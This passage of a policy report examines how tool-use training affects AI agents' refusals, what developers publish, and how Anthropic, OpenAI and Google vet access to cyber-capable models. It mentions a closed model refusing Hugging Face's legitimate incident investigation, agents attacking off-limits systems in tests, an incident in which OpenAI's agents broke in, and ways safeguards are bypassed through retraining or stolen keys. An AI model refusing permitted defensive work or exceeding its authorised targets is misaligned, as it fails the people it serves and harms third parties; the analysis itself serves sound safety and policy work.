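The test also needs enough tasks. If both versions refuse about 90% of 110 unrelated tasks, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to eight points between them. Results also vary between training runs. Cao and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could shift harmful compliance by as much as 26 points. A company releasing one model can test just that model, but a researcher who wants to call a training method safe should test several runs.

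Large developers already make some of these comparisons. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, while still helping with harmless and dual-use security tasks. But this compares finished models, so it can't isolate the effect of one stage of training.

### How far the results apply

Most of the evidence on training comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Hahm and colleagues' results for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash suggest that closed models have the problem too, but both models are now old. Current commercial models may have had more safety training after learning to use tools, and the companies that run them can add filters. A frontier model's refusals may not weaken as much as those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama, but it would be wrong to assume that they don't weaken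 at all.

Automated judges add uncertainty. When Yang and colleagues compared their judge with human raters on 100 requests, the two ranked responses similarly, but the humans rated them less safe on average. The judge sometimes mistook a refined search query for a refusal. Because search training makes repeated searches more common, this error could hide damage from the training. Human reviewers should therefore check a sample of trajectories from both versions, especially those where the agent refused in words but also called a tool.

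Even a reliable result applies only to the weights the developer tested, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model. *Bait* (2026) gives an example where the open model GPT-OSS-20B refused a hacking question before harmful reinforcement learning but not afterwards. A developer who publishes a model's weights therefore can't count on its refusals to stop a determined attacker, however well the model did in the test.

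## Deciding what to publish and what to say about the risk

A project that trains a model to use tools usually produces a paper, code, training tasks, trajectories and model weights. The developers can publish any of these without the others. They can also keep the weights private and offer hosted access, which means running the model on their own computers and letting other people send it requests.

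### What each release gives away

| Release | What a malicious reader gains | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | The idea, and often the settings and prompts needed to repeat it | Code, tasks, a starting model and computing |
| Code | A working version of the method | Tasks, a starting model and computing |
| Training tasks with checkers | An automatic way to reward success at the skills the tasks cover | Training code, a starting model and computing |
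| Trajectories | Worked examples to imitate | A starting model and a little computing |
| Weights | The finished skill, to use or retrain in private | A harness and hardware to run the model |
| Hosted access | The finished skill, for as long as the developer allows it | An account, and requests that get past refusals and monitoring |

How much a release helps an attacker depends on its subject as well as its form. Code for a general training algorithm helps little when anyone can already download GRPO. Security tasks and trajectories help more because they are the hardest part to produce. The checkers that Xiaomi released with MiMo-V2.6's vulnerability tasks do grading that would otherwise require an expert, and Wei and colleagues improved an attacking agent with only 33 trajectories.

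A developer can publish a method in full and still hold back its most sensitive tasks. Trajectories from real use need a separate check for personal details and passwords.

### Why a developer can't take open weights back

Under hosted access, every request passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can record it, block it, suspend the account or withdraw the model. A model with open weights runs on the user's hardware, in a harness the user has chosen. The developer doesn't know who is using it or for what, and any logs belong to the user, who can turn logging off. A licence can forbid misuse, but the developer can't enforce it without first discovering a breach. Removing the download page doesn't affect the copies people already have.

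Anthropic could describe the 2025 espionage campaign in detail because the attackers used a model running on its servers. If they had run a downloaded model, the victims might still have noticed the intrusions, but no AI company would have had a record of what the agent did.

Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that hosted control can expose users' prompts to the provider and exclude people through price or eligibility rules. It also fails when an attacker uses someone else's identity. The hacktivist, for example, worked for a month using stolen API keys.

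### What NeurIPS asks authors

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has authors attach a checklist of 16 questions to their papers. They answer each one "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. Two of the questions concern misuse.

Question 10 is whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. The guidance tells authors to consider three situations: the technology works as intended, it is used as intended but gives wrong results, or someone misuses it. According to the guidance, much research is too basic to have a particular application, but authors should point out any "direct path to any negative applications". A better image generator has such a path, because people can use it to make deepfakes. A generic algorithm for optimising neural networks does not, even though it would help someone train a deepfake generator faster.

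Tool training falls between those two examples. GRPO resembles the generic algorithm, but a method that makes agents better at choosing tools or finishing long tasks is closer to the image generator, since attackers need those same skills. A paper that presents such a method should describe how the method could lead to harm.

Question 11 is narrower and covers safeguards for releasing "data or models that have a high risk for misuse", such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Authors who publish a powerful method and its code, but no data or model, can reasonably answer "not applicable".

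Authors also have uneven incentives to be candid. NeurIPS promises that reviewers will not penalise them for being honest about a paper's limitations, but its guidance on social impacts contains no such promise.

### How five papers answered

In *ToolSearcher*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2026) train a model to find the right tools in a collection of about 16,000. In their discussion of broader impacts, they warn that people could misuse more capable agents to automate harmful actions. Yet they answer "not applicable" to question 11, writing, "The RL training on tool selection does not impose such risk."

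The two answers conflict less than they seem to, because question 11 covers only high-risk data and models. But the justification is an unsupported claim about the training, while the question is about what the authors release. The training did improve a skill that attackers use. The small model Qwen3-4B's score rose from 0.387 to 0.531 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines finding the needed tools with avoiding wrong ones. The authors also state elsewhere in the checklist that they release no new assets, although they offer readers the code and dataset in the abstract.

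*RewardFlow* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds useful steps in failed attempts by linking them to successful attempts that passed through the same point. The paper gives the same answer to question 11, but its reason is better because readers can check it. It explains that the release is code for training on benchmarks, rather than a new model or a scraped dataset.

Two papers led by Yu Li of Southeast University warn about agents' incorrect tool calls but do not discuss malicious users. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *PhGPO*, steer training towards sequences of tools that have worked before. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Before Acting*, present CITA, which trains a second model to compare possible tool calls before the agent makes one.

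In *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, Kim, Ho and colleagues (2026) train a model to follow complicated instructions rather than to use tools. When the model's answers to a training prompt become too similar to learn from, a second model makes the prompt harder. They warn that the same procedure could make a model more likely to follow harmful instructions.

| Method | Harm the authors name | What they recommend or do |
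|---|---|---|
| ToolSearcher | Harmful automation, unsafe tools, privacy leaks | Tool-access control, sandboxing, filtering, human supervision |
| RewardFlow | Harmful automation, tool misuse | Permission controls, monitoring, safety evaluation |
| PhGPO | Incorrect, unintended or unsafe calls | Permissions, lists of approved tools, sandboxing, audit logs, human confirmation |
| CITA | Incorrect calls | Permissions, sandboxing, rate limits, execution logs, human confirmation |
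| LLM-as-a-Tutor | Compliance with harmful instructions | Careful choice of training prompts and tutor; trained weights withheld |

The safeguards for the four tool-use methods protect better against mistakes than against misuse. They help against a malicious user only if someone else runs the agent. A criminal who downloads the code and trains an agent is also its deployer, and has no reason to restrict it.

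### Withholding the weights but publishing the recipe

Kim and colleagues say that withholding their trained weights limits direct misuse. This probably protects little, because they publish the method, the main settings and the prompts, and link to a code repository. Anyone can download the starting model and the training prompts. One training run took 19.22 hours on four H100 processors, or about 77 GPU-hours. A run would cost about $350 at $4.50 per GPU-hour, the upper limit implied by Wei and colleagues' budget.

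The withheld weights are also not the main danger the team describes. The team trained the model on ordinary user prompts, and its average score on three instruction-following tests rose only from 49.1 to 52.0. An attacker who wanted a model that obeyed harmful instructions would train a new one on different prompts. Withholding the weights also means that other researchers can't examine the model's refusals without repeating the training.

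Withholding weights protects more when the training run is expensive, or when it depends on tasks that the developer also keeps private.

### Who is responsible for the safeguards

A critic could object that authors use these statements to assign the work of reducing risk to deployers who never agreed to do it. An author writes that deployers should use permissions and logs, and the conference accepts the statement. Nobody checks whether any deployer has read it, and deployers have no obligation to follow it.

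The authors can fairly reply that a general method has no users to vet, no live agent to restrict and no logs to review. These exist only once somebody deploys a model, perhaps years later and in another country. The paper is the one place where the authors can warn that person about the risk.

The reply is right about vetting and logs, but authors are still responsible for the work they can do themselves. They can test whether their training made the model better at harmful tasks or less likely to refuse them. They can also release code that logs every tool call and asks for approval before a payment or deletion, unless the user turns those features off.

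Safeguards that users can remove may still be worthwhile. Commey analyses them for open weights, and the reasoning carries over to code. If two releases are otherwise equal, adding default safeguards is better when

δ · m > β · f · d

Here m is the harm from opportunistic misuse, by people who use whatever is easy to get, and δ is the share of it that the default safeguards deter. For legitimate users, d is the defensive capability they gain, β is the harm that each unit of it prevents, and f is the share lost because the safeguards hinder their work. Suppose opportunistic misuse would cause 100 units of harm and the safeguards deter 30% of it, preventing 30 units. If defenders would have prevented 150 units and the safeguards make them 10% less effective, they prevent 15 fewer. The safeguards are then worth having, even though a skilled attacker will remove them.

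### A sample statement

Suppose a team has invented StepBack, a method that trains agents to recover from failed tool calls. The numbers below are invented too. A sound impact statement could be this short:

> StepBack makes agents better at recovering from errors, so it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or open fraudulent accounts with less supervision. On 200 security tasks, it raised our model's success rate from 18% to 24%. The best open-weight model, on which we have not tested StepBack, already scores 31%. Our model also made harmful tool calls on 19% of harmful tasks after training, up from 12%, although it refused in words just as often. We are therefore releasing the code and the harmless training tasks but not the trained weights, although anyone could reproduce them for about $400. By default, our code logs every tool call and asks for approval before payments and deletions,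 which protects honest users from mistakes but won't stop an attacker who turns these features off.

The second sentence matters most for a method, because the team admits there that it doesn't know what StepBack would add to a stronger model. In the statement, the team also doesn't overstate how protective the withheld weights or the default settings are.

A team that can't run 200 security tasks should say that it did not measure misuse. That is more useful to a deployer than an assurance that the benefits outweigh the risks. Dai and colleagues end their discussion with such an assurance, but they don't estimate the benefits or the risks.

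### Whom withholding delays

People who favour withholding a dangerous model usually hope to gain time. Commey uses a welfare model to examine who would be delayed. The groups considered are sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, who can steal a dangerous model, copy it or find a foreign substitute, as well as opportunistic attackers and a large, scattered population of defenders.

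If a group finds substitutes at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Releasing the model immediately therefore raises the group's expected capability at that time by

gain = q · e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to the group. Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Opportunistic attackers have a rate close to zero.

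| Group | λ | Chance of having no substitute after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 39% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | About 0 | About 100% |

If the model is equally useful to everyone, release gives the most new capability to opportunistic attackers, less to defenders, and the least to sophisticated attackers, many of whom would have found a substitute anyway. Someone worried about amateur criminals and someone worried about foreign intelligence services can therefore start from the same assumptions and reach opposite conclusions about release.

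The first comparison also reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. With rates of 0.2 for sophisticated attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds about 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders'.

Commey then compares four release policies, counting harm, the benefits of wider access and the drawback of being unable to recall a model. The table gives each policy's welfare score under the baseline assumptions (higher is better) and how often it came first across 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

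| Policy | Baseline score | Came first |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with default safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The percentages depend on which assumptions the analyst allows, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access came first in 7.7% of cases when the ranges were narrow and 32.3% when they were wide. The baseline values are also illustrative, not measured. The model is more useful for identifying what a developer needs to find out than for choosing a policy.

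One such quantity is how quickly defenders can act on early access. A head start helps only if they deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of this is

P = μ / (μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the attackers' rate. With the baseline rates of 2.5 for deployment and 0.95 for attackers, a one-year head start works about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, it works 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely would barely help.

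Commey assumes that the developer's choices about data and training code stay fixed, so the results don't show whether developers should publish a training method. Keeping a method secret does little to delay a well-funded group that could invent something similar, but it may delay small security teams and amateur attackers.

### The argument over open weights

Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 supports the case for openness. While responding to the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the company used an open-weight model because a closed model had refused to help. Investigating an attack can involve malicious code and stolen passwords, and a request to explain them can look much like a request to use them. A defender running an open model doesn't depend on another company's filter to distinguish the two, and can keep the evidence on its own computers.

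This is one case, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open models. A closed model with an exception for vetted defenders might have worked as well, if the company had arranged access before the emergency.

Open weights have other benefits, including lower costs, privacy and the freedom to inspect or adapt a model. But as Commey points out about Meta's case for its open Llama models, wider access improves security only when the additional users deploy protections.

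The case against releasing the weights is that an attacker can also run the model without a filter, and the developer cannot see this or withdraw the model if someone later discovers a dangerous ability. This objection is much stronger for a model that is ahead of other open-weight models in security skills than for one that is behind them. The 32-billion-parameter models from Cyber-Zero and CTF-Dojo, for example, barely outscored a model that anyone could already download.

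A developer who is unsure whether to publish a model's weights can start with hosted access, because it can publish them later but can't undo a release. Before publishing, the developer should test what the model can do after someone retrains it for harm. Commey notes that OpenAI did this with its gpt-oss models before releasing their weights in 2025.

### Official guidance and export rules

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, second public draft, January 2025) recommends that developers assess misuse risk before deploying a model and adopt safeguards in proportion to it. It also notes that developers have few ways to undo a release once the weights are widely available. The guidance is voluntary and concerns models, so it is of limited help to a university group that publishes only a training method.

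Export rules generally don't apply to technology that has already been published. US export regulations exclude most published technology and software. China proposed a similar exemption on 16 October 2026, in draft controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would exempt technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. Other open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces.

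ToolSearcher would presumably be exempt because researchers at Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Ant Group have already published it, but an unpublished method on the list would not be. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance.

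## Deciding who may use the model

A developer that keeps a model on its own computers can choose who uses it and what they may do with it. The choice is hardest in security work, because an honest tester and a criminal may send the same request. If someone asks an agent to break into a company's payroll system, the developer can't tell from the wording whether the company hired them to try. With user access control, the developer tries to find out by checking who the user is.

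### Blocking, checking and withdrawing

Companies usually start by blocking risky work for everyone. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cyber work because security skills are dual-use. Ordinary customers can still ask Claude to review code, fix known problems and sort through security alerts.

Companies train the model to refuse some requests. They also use a separate program, called a classifier, to screen the model's inputs and outputs and block anything that looks dangerous. A company can switch off the classifier for one customer fairly easily, but changing what the model refuses generally takes more training.

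People with a good reason to do blocked work can apply for an exception. The company checks who they are and what they do, then gives them some or all of the restricted abilities, often in tiers. It can also reduce a customer's access. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT 6 Astra*, OpenAI trained that model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. OpenAI can also close an account.

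### The misuse–use trade-off

Blocking also affects people doing legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. In July, a closed model refused to help Hugging Face investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses of AI also hinders good ones, and a broader restriction usually stops more of both. They suggest judging a restriction by multiplying two ratios:

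(M · h) / (U · v) × (TP · e) / (FP · f)

The first ratio compares the harm at stake from misuse with the value at stake from legitimate use. M is the number of misuses and h is their average harm, while U is the number of legitimate uses and v is their average value. The second ratio measures how well the restriction targets misuse. TP is the share of misuses it catches, and FP is the share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake. For the uses it catches, e is the fraction of a misuse's harm that it prevents, and f is the fraction of a legitimate use's value that it destroys.

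The formula multiplies out to the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost. A result above 1 means the restriction does more good than harm, before counting the cost of running it.

Anderljung and Hazell argue in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that restricting access is most justified when misuse would be very harmful, when other measures don't work well enough alone, and when the restriction can be targeted precisely. Agents that attack computer systems meet the first condition and, increasingly, the second, because they leave victims little time to respond. Targeting the restriction is harder, but vetting helps because a person's identity and work history usually reveal more about their intentions than a single request does.

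### Ten thousand applicants

Suppose 10,000 people apply to use a model that can write working attacks, and 1% of them are malicious. The company's check catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly rejects 5% of the honest applicants. It therefore lets in 10 of the 100 attackers and shuts out 495 of the 9,900 honest applicants.

The check reduces the proportion of attackers among the model's users from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940. But about 85% of the people it rejects are honest, because far more honest people than attackers apply.

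Whether this is worthwhile depends on the stakes. The check stops 90 attackers at the price of 495 honest users, so it does more good than damage if

90 · h > 495 · v, or h > 5.5 · v

where h is now the harm an average attacker would do with the model and v is the good an average honest user would do. One attacker with a capable agent can break into dozens of organisations, so a ratio of 5.5 is easy to believe for exploit development. It would be absurd for a tool that summarises security news.

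The company could also be stricter or more forgiving.

| Policy | Attackers admitted | Honest applicants shut out |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 0 |
| The check above | 10 | 495 |
| A stricter check that catches 95% and wrongly rejects 15% | 5 | 1,485 |
| The original check, with a second try for everyone it rejects | 19 | 25 |

The stricter check stops five more attackers but shuts out 990 more honest people, which makes sense only if an attacker does at least 198 times as much harm as an honest user does good. This supports having tiers, because a company can justify many wrongful rejections for its most dangerous abilities but very few for the milder ones.

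Allowing a second try lets in nine more attackers and 470 more honest applicants. This does more good than harm unless the harm from one attacker is more than about 52 times the good from one honest applicant. The calculation unrealistically assumes that the two tries are independent. An honest applicant who left out a document can supply it on the second try, but an attacker may also learn which forgery failed.

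The 10 attackers who get through are also probably the best at deception and may be the most capable in other ways, so stopping 90% of attackers could prevent much less than 90% of the harm. A company will have trouble measuring how well its screening works, because honest applicants complain when it rejects them, but attackers it admits by mistake try to stay unnoticed.

### Anthropic's three tiers

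Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is one company's approach to these problems. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic merged two existing schemes into one with three tiers. All three tiers include its Mythos models, which are its most capable for security work. The table summarises the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
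| Main uses | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests, attack tools, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

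An individual who applies for Defense Access needs a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work.

Red Team Access is for people who attack systems with the owner's permission, so Anthropic wants proof that they do this for a living. An established testing firm can qualify with one credential in its own name, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with relevant certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted piece of work.

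A company's own red team, the staff who play the attacker in tests, must name its leader and give its approximate size. It must also show that the company has a serious security programme, give evidence of the team's skill, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

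Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have permission to test critical systems and must explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power station doesn't by itself qualify a company, since most operators need only defensive help. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

The applicant must also confirm that it protects its own accounts. For Defense Access, it must use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, it must use a second proof that a fake login page can't capture, and it may no longer use long-lived keys. The higher tiers already require this stronger login, as well as background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. Specialized Access adds a single company-wide login system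 and malware protection on every device.

Anthropic can enforce some of these rules itself. In its developer console, the two higher tiers don't work until the customer turns off API keys, and an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back under. For others, such as background checks, the application relies on the organisation's attestation.

In every tier, including Specialized, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The programme relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so a vetted penetration tester gets no extra help with biology. Enrolled users must generally also let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse.

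### Serving other people's customers

Vetting a company achieves little if the company can pass the model on to anyone who pays. By default, Anthropic's approval therefore covers only work on an organisation's own systems and independent research into flaws, provided the research follows the programme's rules. A security firm needs separate approval for each service or product it sells.

A firm with Defense Access can apply to run a managed service, in which its staff use Claude and give the customer finished work that they have reviewed. The customer never writes instructions for the model or sees its raw output. The firm can also apply to sell a defensive product, as long as customers can't direct the model through it. Anthropic aims to review either kind of application in about a week. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model, and a firm that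 serves customers without approval can lose its access.

OpenAI has been more permissive here. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that, in June, the company began letting approved security vendors build a trusted-access version of GPT-5.5 into their products and services. This gives more defenders access, but it also makes the vendors responsible for controlling users whom OpenAI may never have vetted.

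### What Glasswing found

The best evidence for giving vetted defenders a powerful model comes from Project Glasswing, one of the schemes that Anthropic merged into the new programme. It began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company did not plan to release the model generally. It gave access to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In early tests, Anthropic had used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

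Partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Anthropic found another 5,500 between April and October through its own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 flaws have so far been rated critical or high severity. The partners' total comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

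Even the lower figure is a strong argument against withholding such a model from everyone. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic needed to vet users, because the same partners could have found the same flaws under an unrestricted release. The argument for vetting is that attackers would have been searching too. The total also does not show how many of these flaws the partners could have found with models already on sale.

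Finding a flaw also does not protect anyone until someone fixes it. When Anthropic (2026) launched a further security effort in October, it acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI introduced two access tiers in August 2026. Daybreak Blue, the tier later involved in the dispute over training data, gives vetted defenders the company's general models without the filters that normally screen security requests. Daybreak Red offers models OpenAI trained specifically for tasks such as exploit development, partly to make them refuse less.

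Removing a filter is very different from retraining a model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often models carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining higher privileges on a system.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
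| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

On these requests, removing the filters made almost no difference because GPT-5.6 Sol itself still refused. Blue is more useful for everyday defensive work that the filters block by mistake. The Red result also shows how much depends on vetting, since GPT-5.6-Cyber itself would do very little to stop an attacker who got into the programme.

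OpenAI checks applicants' identities, asks them to sign legal statements about their work, limits them to approved uses and monitors what they do. Since 1 September, individual account holders have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves their identity at login. Individuals can apply for either of OpenAI's tiers, but Anthropic offers them only Defense Access.

On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of those flaws, 588 were previously unknown. The exploits could let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take complete control of it. In a similar study in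 July, researchers using GPT-5.6 Sol produced less than a fifth as many exploits.

OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, notes that the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra has the same rating. Irregular, an outside security lab, found the two models broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Neither got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own tests. The difference between the models is therefore partly that GPT-6 Cyber refuses fewer cybersecurity requests.

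The first users are selected Daybreak Red customers, and OpenAI planned to admit the rest of the tier over the following weeks. By default, their software can call the model only from approved networks. Defenders of critical infrastructure have a separate group within the tier. Johnson says that OpenAI has tightened its identity and account requirements and that the model checks in with the company more often when a user makes a high-risk request.

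OpenAI also tested whether the agent would attack only the systems it was told to, by giving it a difficult target surrounded by easier ones that were off limits. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked a forbidden system in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI saw no violations when it included the instructions.

Google has adopted a similar approach. Its Fairwind programme gives vetted defenders access to Gemini 4 Argon without the usual cyber restrictions.

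### The US government's part

In June 2026, the US government began influencing which customers could use new models. President Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for examining the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release. The order described companies' participation as voluntary. But that same month, a directive barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by taking both offline days after unveiling them.

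AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer of the two. The same day, OpenAI said that, at the administration's request, it would offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to government-approved customers. OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 customers.

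These limits did not last. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol more widely in July, and by October Anthropic was listing a newer version of Fable as generally available. The government still has a say in who gets Anthropic's Specialized Access.

A list of 20 customers is an extreme version of the trade-off. It probably keeps out nearly every attacker, but it also keeps out nearly every defender. Critics objected even more to how the government chose the customers. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that it was deciding "company by company" who got the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes strong demand for the "trusted partner" programme, which gives companies advanced models before the public gets them, and confusion among outsiders about how it works. OpenAI went along with the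 June restrictions but said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

The government has a reasonable claim to a say in who may use the model, since its intelligence agencies may know that an apparently respectable applicant is working for a hostile state. That would justify letting it object to particular customers. It is a weaker reason for keeping the criteria unclear, because an honest company can't show that it qualifies if it doesn't know what the government wants.

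### Stolen accounts and insiders

Vetting checks the person who applied, who may not be the person using the account a month later. The hacktivist with the stolen API keys, for example, never had to pass a check.

The new login rules address this. If every key expires after seven days, a thief must steal at least five to keep working for a month, and each theft is another chance to be caught. A hardware security key protects against a stolen password, and a list of approved networks makes a stolen API key useless elsewhere. But none of this reliably stops an attacker who has taken over an employee's computer and can work from inside the approved network. Seven days may also be enough time for an attack, given how fast agents can now break into companies.

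Insiders are harder to stop because their access is genuine. Limiting the number of users helps more than it may seem to. If each user has a chance q of misusing the model or losing control of their account in a given year, the chance that at least one of n users does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 0.1%, an invented figure, the probability is 2.5% for 25 users, 7.2% for 75 and 63% for 1,000. Anthropic also restricts the two higher tiers to members of the team named in the application, so a manager can't give spare places to other people. Defense Access has no default limit, which is easier to justify because its users can do less damage.

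### Attackers with other models

The most serious objection is that an attacker can avoid the vetting by using an open-weight model. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which anyone can download, already achieves more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ExploitGym. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure* reports that in June, Anthropic expected models with powerful cyber capabilities to become widely available within six to 12 months, including to malicious users. If that forecast is right, much of the capability that made Mythos Preview too dangerous to release in April 2026 could be freely available by the middle of 2027.

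Writing about software that can design toxins, Anderljung and Hazell reply that some people will always be able to build their own model, but that reducing their number is still worthwhile. Criminals' behaviour supports this for now. The attacker who hijacked an AI vendor's testing system was hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, which would have been a waste of effort if a free model were just as good.

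Still, if open models keep improving, access control only delays misuse. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) accepts that restricting the model is a practical response but argues that other software must still withstand equivalent models once anyone can get them. A company that restricts a model should therefore count the flaws defenders have fixed as well as those they have found. It should also relax the restriction once comparable open models exist, because the restriction would then mostly inconvenience honest users.

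### Small teams and other countries

O'Shei mainly objects that the delay benefits large firms, which can manage the paperwork and security controls. The volunteers who maintain the open-source software those firms depend on often can't, although attackers will examine their code just as closely.

Anthropic's rules partly address this. An open-source maintainer can apply for Defense Access as an individual on an ordinary paid plan, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. It also offers open-source projects free security scans that don't require maintainers to run a model themselves. OpenAI relies partly on intermediaries. According to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, partner firms can use its restricted models on behalf of organisations that have no specialised AI programme.

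The complaint is stronger for people who do offensive work. Freelance penetration testers can't get Red Team Access from Anthropic as individuals, however skilled they are, and a new firm without a recognised credential may have to wait until it is a year old. Free scans don't help them, because they compete for work against firms that have the model. OpenAI considers individuals for Daybreak Red, which is fairer but means judging people who have no employer to vouch for or supervise them.

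Other countries depend on decisions made in the United States. Techzine's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 200 organizations* reports that the members who joined in June came from more than fifteen countries, and that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly gained access too. But that same month, the directive against foreign nationals showed how quickly the US government could override a company's choices. A hospital in Brazil that relies on an American model for its security has no say in these decisions. It can reduce the risk of losing access by keeping an open-weight model as a backup, even a weaker one.

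### The company as judge

Anthropic reserves the right to review, narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A security firm could lose a tool its business depends on if a classifier wrongly flags a legitimate test as misuse. The company making the decision may also be the firm's competitor, since both Anthropic and OpenAI sell security products.

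Companies have good reasons to keep some discretion. An agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, so a company that sees a likely attack should suspend the account first and investigate afterwards. Anderljung and Hazell point out that rules against misuse often work best when their details stay private, just as speed cameras work less well when drivers know where they are. If Anthropic published what triggers a suspension, attackers would stay just below the threshold.

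Neither reason requires the company to make the final decision. It can suspend an account at once, keep its detection methods secret, and still tell the customer which rule it thinks they broke. Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days, which helps someone who forgot a document but may not help someone it misjudged. An outside reviewer who could see the evidence in confidence would better protect misjudged applicants. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body, bringing together companies and public organisations, might be the best long-term home for large security projects such as Glasswing. That body could also hear appeals about access.

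## Limiting what a deployed agent may do

A company that passes a developer's vetting can still connect the model to its own systems carelessly. As the deployer, it runs the agent and decides which tools the agent gets, what each tool may do, and when a person has to approve an action.

### Sorting tools by their effects

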